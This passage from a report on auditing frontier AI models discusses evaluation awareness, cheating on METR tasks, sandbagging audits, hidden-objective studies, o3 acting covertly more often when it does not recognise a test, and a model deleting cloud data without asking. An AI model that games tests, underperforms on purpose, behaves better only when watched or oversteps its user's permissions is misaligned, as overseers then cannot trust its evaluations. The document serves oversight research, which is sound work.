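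Some of the damage is avoidable. Anthropic and OpenAI have named their evaluators publicly, so people would notice if a report never appeared. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to state when a company may restrict or end access, with quick independent mediation of disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an "adverse inference", citing international and American accounting standards as precedents. Those standards are milder than the phrase suggests, because an accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't conclude that the accounts are false.

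An auditor can also accept a company's help without relying on its honesty. The company can explain its systems and open its records, while the auditor chooses the samples, checks that the audited model is the one in use, and calculates the results both with and without assuming the company is honest. A third party can keep a copy of the evidence as the auditor collects it. The contract should also let the auditor publish whatever it found before its access ended, because a company has less to gain from ending an audit if it can't suppress the findings.

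## Results when the model may recognise the test

An audit can produce a misleading result even when the developer is honest, supplies the right model and opens all its records. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, or it may get a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Even after 300 answers without a failure, the true failure rate could be about 10% if the model recognised nine in ten of the requests as a test and answered those safely. Sending requests from ordinary customer accounts can expose a dishonest developer, but it won't solve this problem if the requests look like a test.

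### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors can find a problem when they don't know what it is. They trained a language model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate, and it began adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or training.

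Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and didn't find it. This fits the view that auditors need deep access, but the experiment was small. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with only queries. That team lacked the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered.

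The search was probably easier than a real one. Marks and colleagues taught the model about the errors partly through documents they made up, and a team with the training data could search for these. An objective that arises by accident might leave no such documents.

Later work suggests that deep access is useful but less decisive. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that didn't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internals. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could therefore use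 extra training without deciding whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of programming tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses them to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

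GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
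| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, as Transformer points out, but it would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three out of five) if the auditor discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure puts the model's time horizon below 16 hours, and the other two rules put it above.

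The auditor wants to know how often the model would have solved the tasks honestly, but none of the rules measures this. Discarding the runs in which the model cheats makes it look better than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, while counting those runs as failures makes it look worse than it is if it could have solved the tasks anyway.

METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. They all depend on how well METR detected the cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why that interval is so wide. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team could get a different cheating rate from the same model.

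The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the setting does matter. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute saw the model attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cybersecurity tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. A reader who saw only that result would think cheating was becoming less common.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR was right to publish all three estimates. In a joint audit, two teams with identical logs could report 11 hours and 71 hours if they treated cheating differently. They should agree beforehand on what counts as cheating and who decides doubtful cases, then publish the result under every rule.

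### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Testers usually measure it by reading the model's reasoning and counting remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote. This method misses recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

Apollo Research and OpenAI examined o3 in 2025, using tests that gave it an opportunity to deceive someone, for instance by falsifying a log. To find out whether recognising a test changed its behaviour, they edited its reasoning. They deleted the remarks about a test from some runs, inserted such remarks into others, and measured how often o3 then acted covertly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the rates:

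| Runs | Covert actions with the remarks | Covert actions without them |
|---|---|---|
| o3 had written remarks, and the researchers deleted them | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 had written none, and the researchers inserted some | 18.6% | 24.5% |

Deleting the remarks raised the rate to almost exactly that of the runs in which o3 made none. This is good evidence that recognising a test caused some of the better behaviour. Inserting remarks closed only about half the gap. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that Apollo doesn't fully know why the effect isn't larger. One possibility he mentioned is that editing the visible text leaves other causes untouched.

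In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3 through a stage of training that aimed only at making it more capable. The share of samples with these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training itself included no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

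Hobbhahn said some of the alignment training that Apollo and OpenAI tried on o3 at least doubled the rate. The rate rose even though they had removed training examples that mentioned a test. He expects the same at any company that trains models this way.

The rate also depends on what the model has to gain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model in one version of a test that a high score would prevent its release, and in another that a low score would. The model's remarks about being tested became more common over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. A rate from a single scenario is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would recognise other tests.

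Measurements from 2026 vary a great deal:

| Model | Tester | Evidence | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (one checkpoint) | Apollo | Written reasoning | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | Written reasoning | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | Two tests of whether it would sabotage safety research | 3.2% and 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Written reasoning | 0.8% |
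| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Internal activations | 6.5% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the fall from 43% to 16% may reflect GPT-5.6 Sol writing such thoughts down less often rather than having fewer of them. This matters because Claude Mythos Preview's activations showed signs of recognition about eight times as often as its written reasoning did. The UK institute advised caution about comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the older models because it could not read the older models' full reasoning, as it could for GPT-5.6 Sol.

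A model can recognise a test and still misjudge its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests of deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Recognition can therefore raise or lower a score, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the scale from the lie detection study, where guessing scores 0.5. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

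This measures what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. It also assumes that they answer honestly. The wording of the question mattered a lot. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of transcripts from some programming and office tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the tasks, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about the tasks' origin. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is large when only 0.13 separates the best model from the worst.

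The real conversations also introduced a bias. Every model, whichever company made it, judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most realistic. If one team takes its examples of real use from Claude and another from GPT, they could rank the same models differently.

### Problems that the final version may not show

Most outside evaluators test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this is too late to rule out scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Evaluators can catch a scheming model if it misbehaves where they can see it, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. If neither is true of the finished model, testing it won't reveal the scheming. An earlier version may have hidden its misbehaviour less well, or its reasoning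 may have been easier to understand. Apollo thinks scheming would likely be easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

The best evidence for this comes from the o3 study. In the test with the falsified log, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in its capabilities training, and in 54.9% it reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it. In the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped putting its thoughts about grading and monitoring into words. Someone who tested only the released version would have had no reason to raise this question, because the result was excellent.

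The final version still needs testing. In the test where a high score would prevent release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine three kinds of material, all of which only the developer can supply:

| Material | What it can show | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the model | When a tendency appeared and when it faded | Competitors could copy the model from large amounts of its reasoning |
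| Training data and scored attempts | Whether training rewarded the tendency | Leaks of training methods |
| A record of decisions during training | What the developer did about warning signs | Smaller, since it can redact the record |

The record of decisions is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most useful. A developer that sees bad behaviour during training will keep making changes until the behaviour stops. Suppose each change has an 80% chance of curing the problem and a 20% chance of only hiding it from the developer's tests. After ten independent changes, there is an 89% chance that at least one problem is still there. Each change may have been reasonable, and the final test results would look the same whether the problems were cured or hidden.

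METR similarly worries that models that misbehave less might only have learned to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and it may become more concerned if later models misbehave much less. A developer could fairly object that this reasoning treats both many incidents and few incidents as grounds for concern. Training records can help by showing whether the developer removed the cause of an incident or only trained the model until the signs disappeared. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* tells evaluators to examine both a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse.

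Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading people that they are necessary, but it acknowledges the difficulties. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside an experiment, so nobody knows exactly what to look for. Outsiders need access to training records to learn how to read them, but developers don't want to give access to people who lack that skill. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from a short stretch between two versions that behave differently. Evaluators can do this while training continues, so it needn't delay a release. Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI, which covers training results and checkpoints, is a chance to test this approach.

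Tests built from records of a model's everyday use may be harder for models to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations from inside the company, cuts them off partway and has a new model continue them with simulated tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the real continuations from its own simulated ones, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, not far from the 50% it would get by guessing.

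GPT-5.6 Sol almost never wrote about grading or monitoring in these simulations. But it took more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of actual use inside OpenAI showed a similar increase, so the method seems to predict real behaviour fairly well. However, it covers only situations that have already come up, which may not include the most dangerous ones. An outside evaluator can use it only if the developer shares the conversations or runs the simulations on the evaluator's behalf.

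Access to activations helps evaluators detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it does. Anthropic has measured this recognition and also suppressed the internal signals linked to it in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased, according to Apollo Research, which wants outside evaluators to have the same tool whenever a developer uses it internally. This is reasonable, because without the tool evaluators can only report how a model behaves when it might recognise the test, even though the developer can see how it behaves when it doesn't.

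### When everyone uses the same test

A common protocol could make this problem worse, because scenarios used by every institute and company are more likely to end up in training data, and models will have more chances to learn what a test looks like. Hobbhahn reported that one version of o3 often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before. OpenAI says testers can treat an evaluation in which the model reasons about grading much like one whose questions have leaked.

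Suppose a model misbehaves in 24% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 12% when it does. If it recognises a new test 20% of the time, testers will measure a rate of about 22%. After everyone has used the test for a few years, the model may recognise it 90% of the time, and testers will measure about 13%. The measured rate falls by about 40%, although the model hasn't changed. Two institutes that share the test will both measure about 13%, so their agreement won't reveal the error.

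Models can recognise even a private test they have never seen, because its style is artificial. A scenario may also seem realistic to one model but not to another. Hobbhahn said Apollo once had to change a scenario about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini because o4-mini didn't accept that a model called o4 existed. Another model might have found the scenario plausible. Identical wording therefore doesn't guarantee that two models face an equivalent test, and neither does an identical temperature setting.

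The parties to a joint audit could agree on the scoring, the number of attempts and the definition of cheating, and each could write new scenarios to a common specification. They would lose some of the precision of comparing results task by task. To keep part of that precision, they could also run a small common set of scenarios and retire it after a few audits.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A joint audit could do this for both the common scenarios and the new ones. If a model behaves much better on the common scenarios and recognises them more often, the auditors should trust the results from the new scenarios more.
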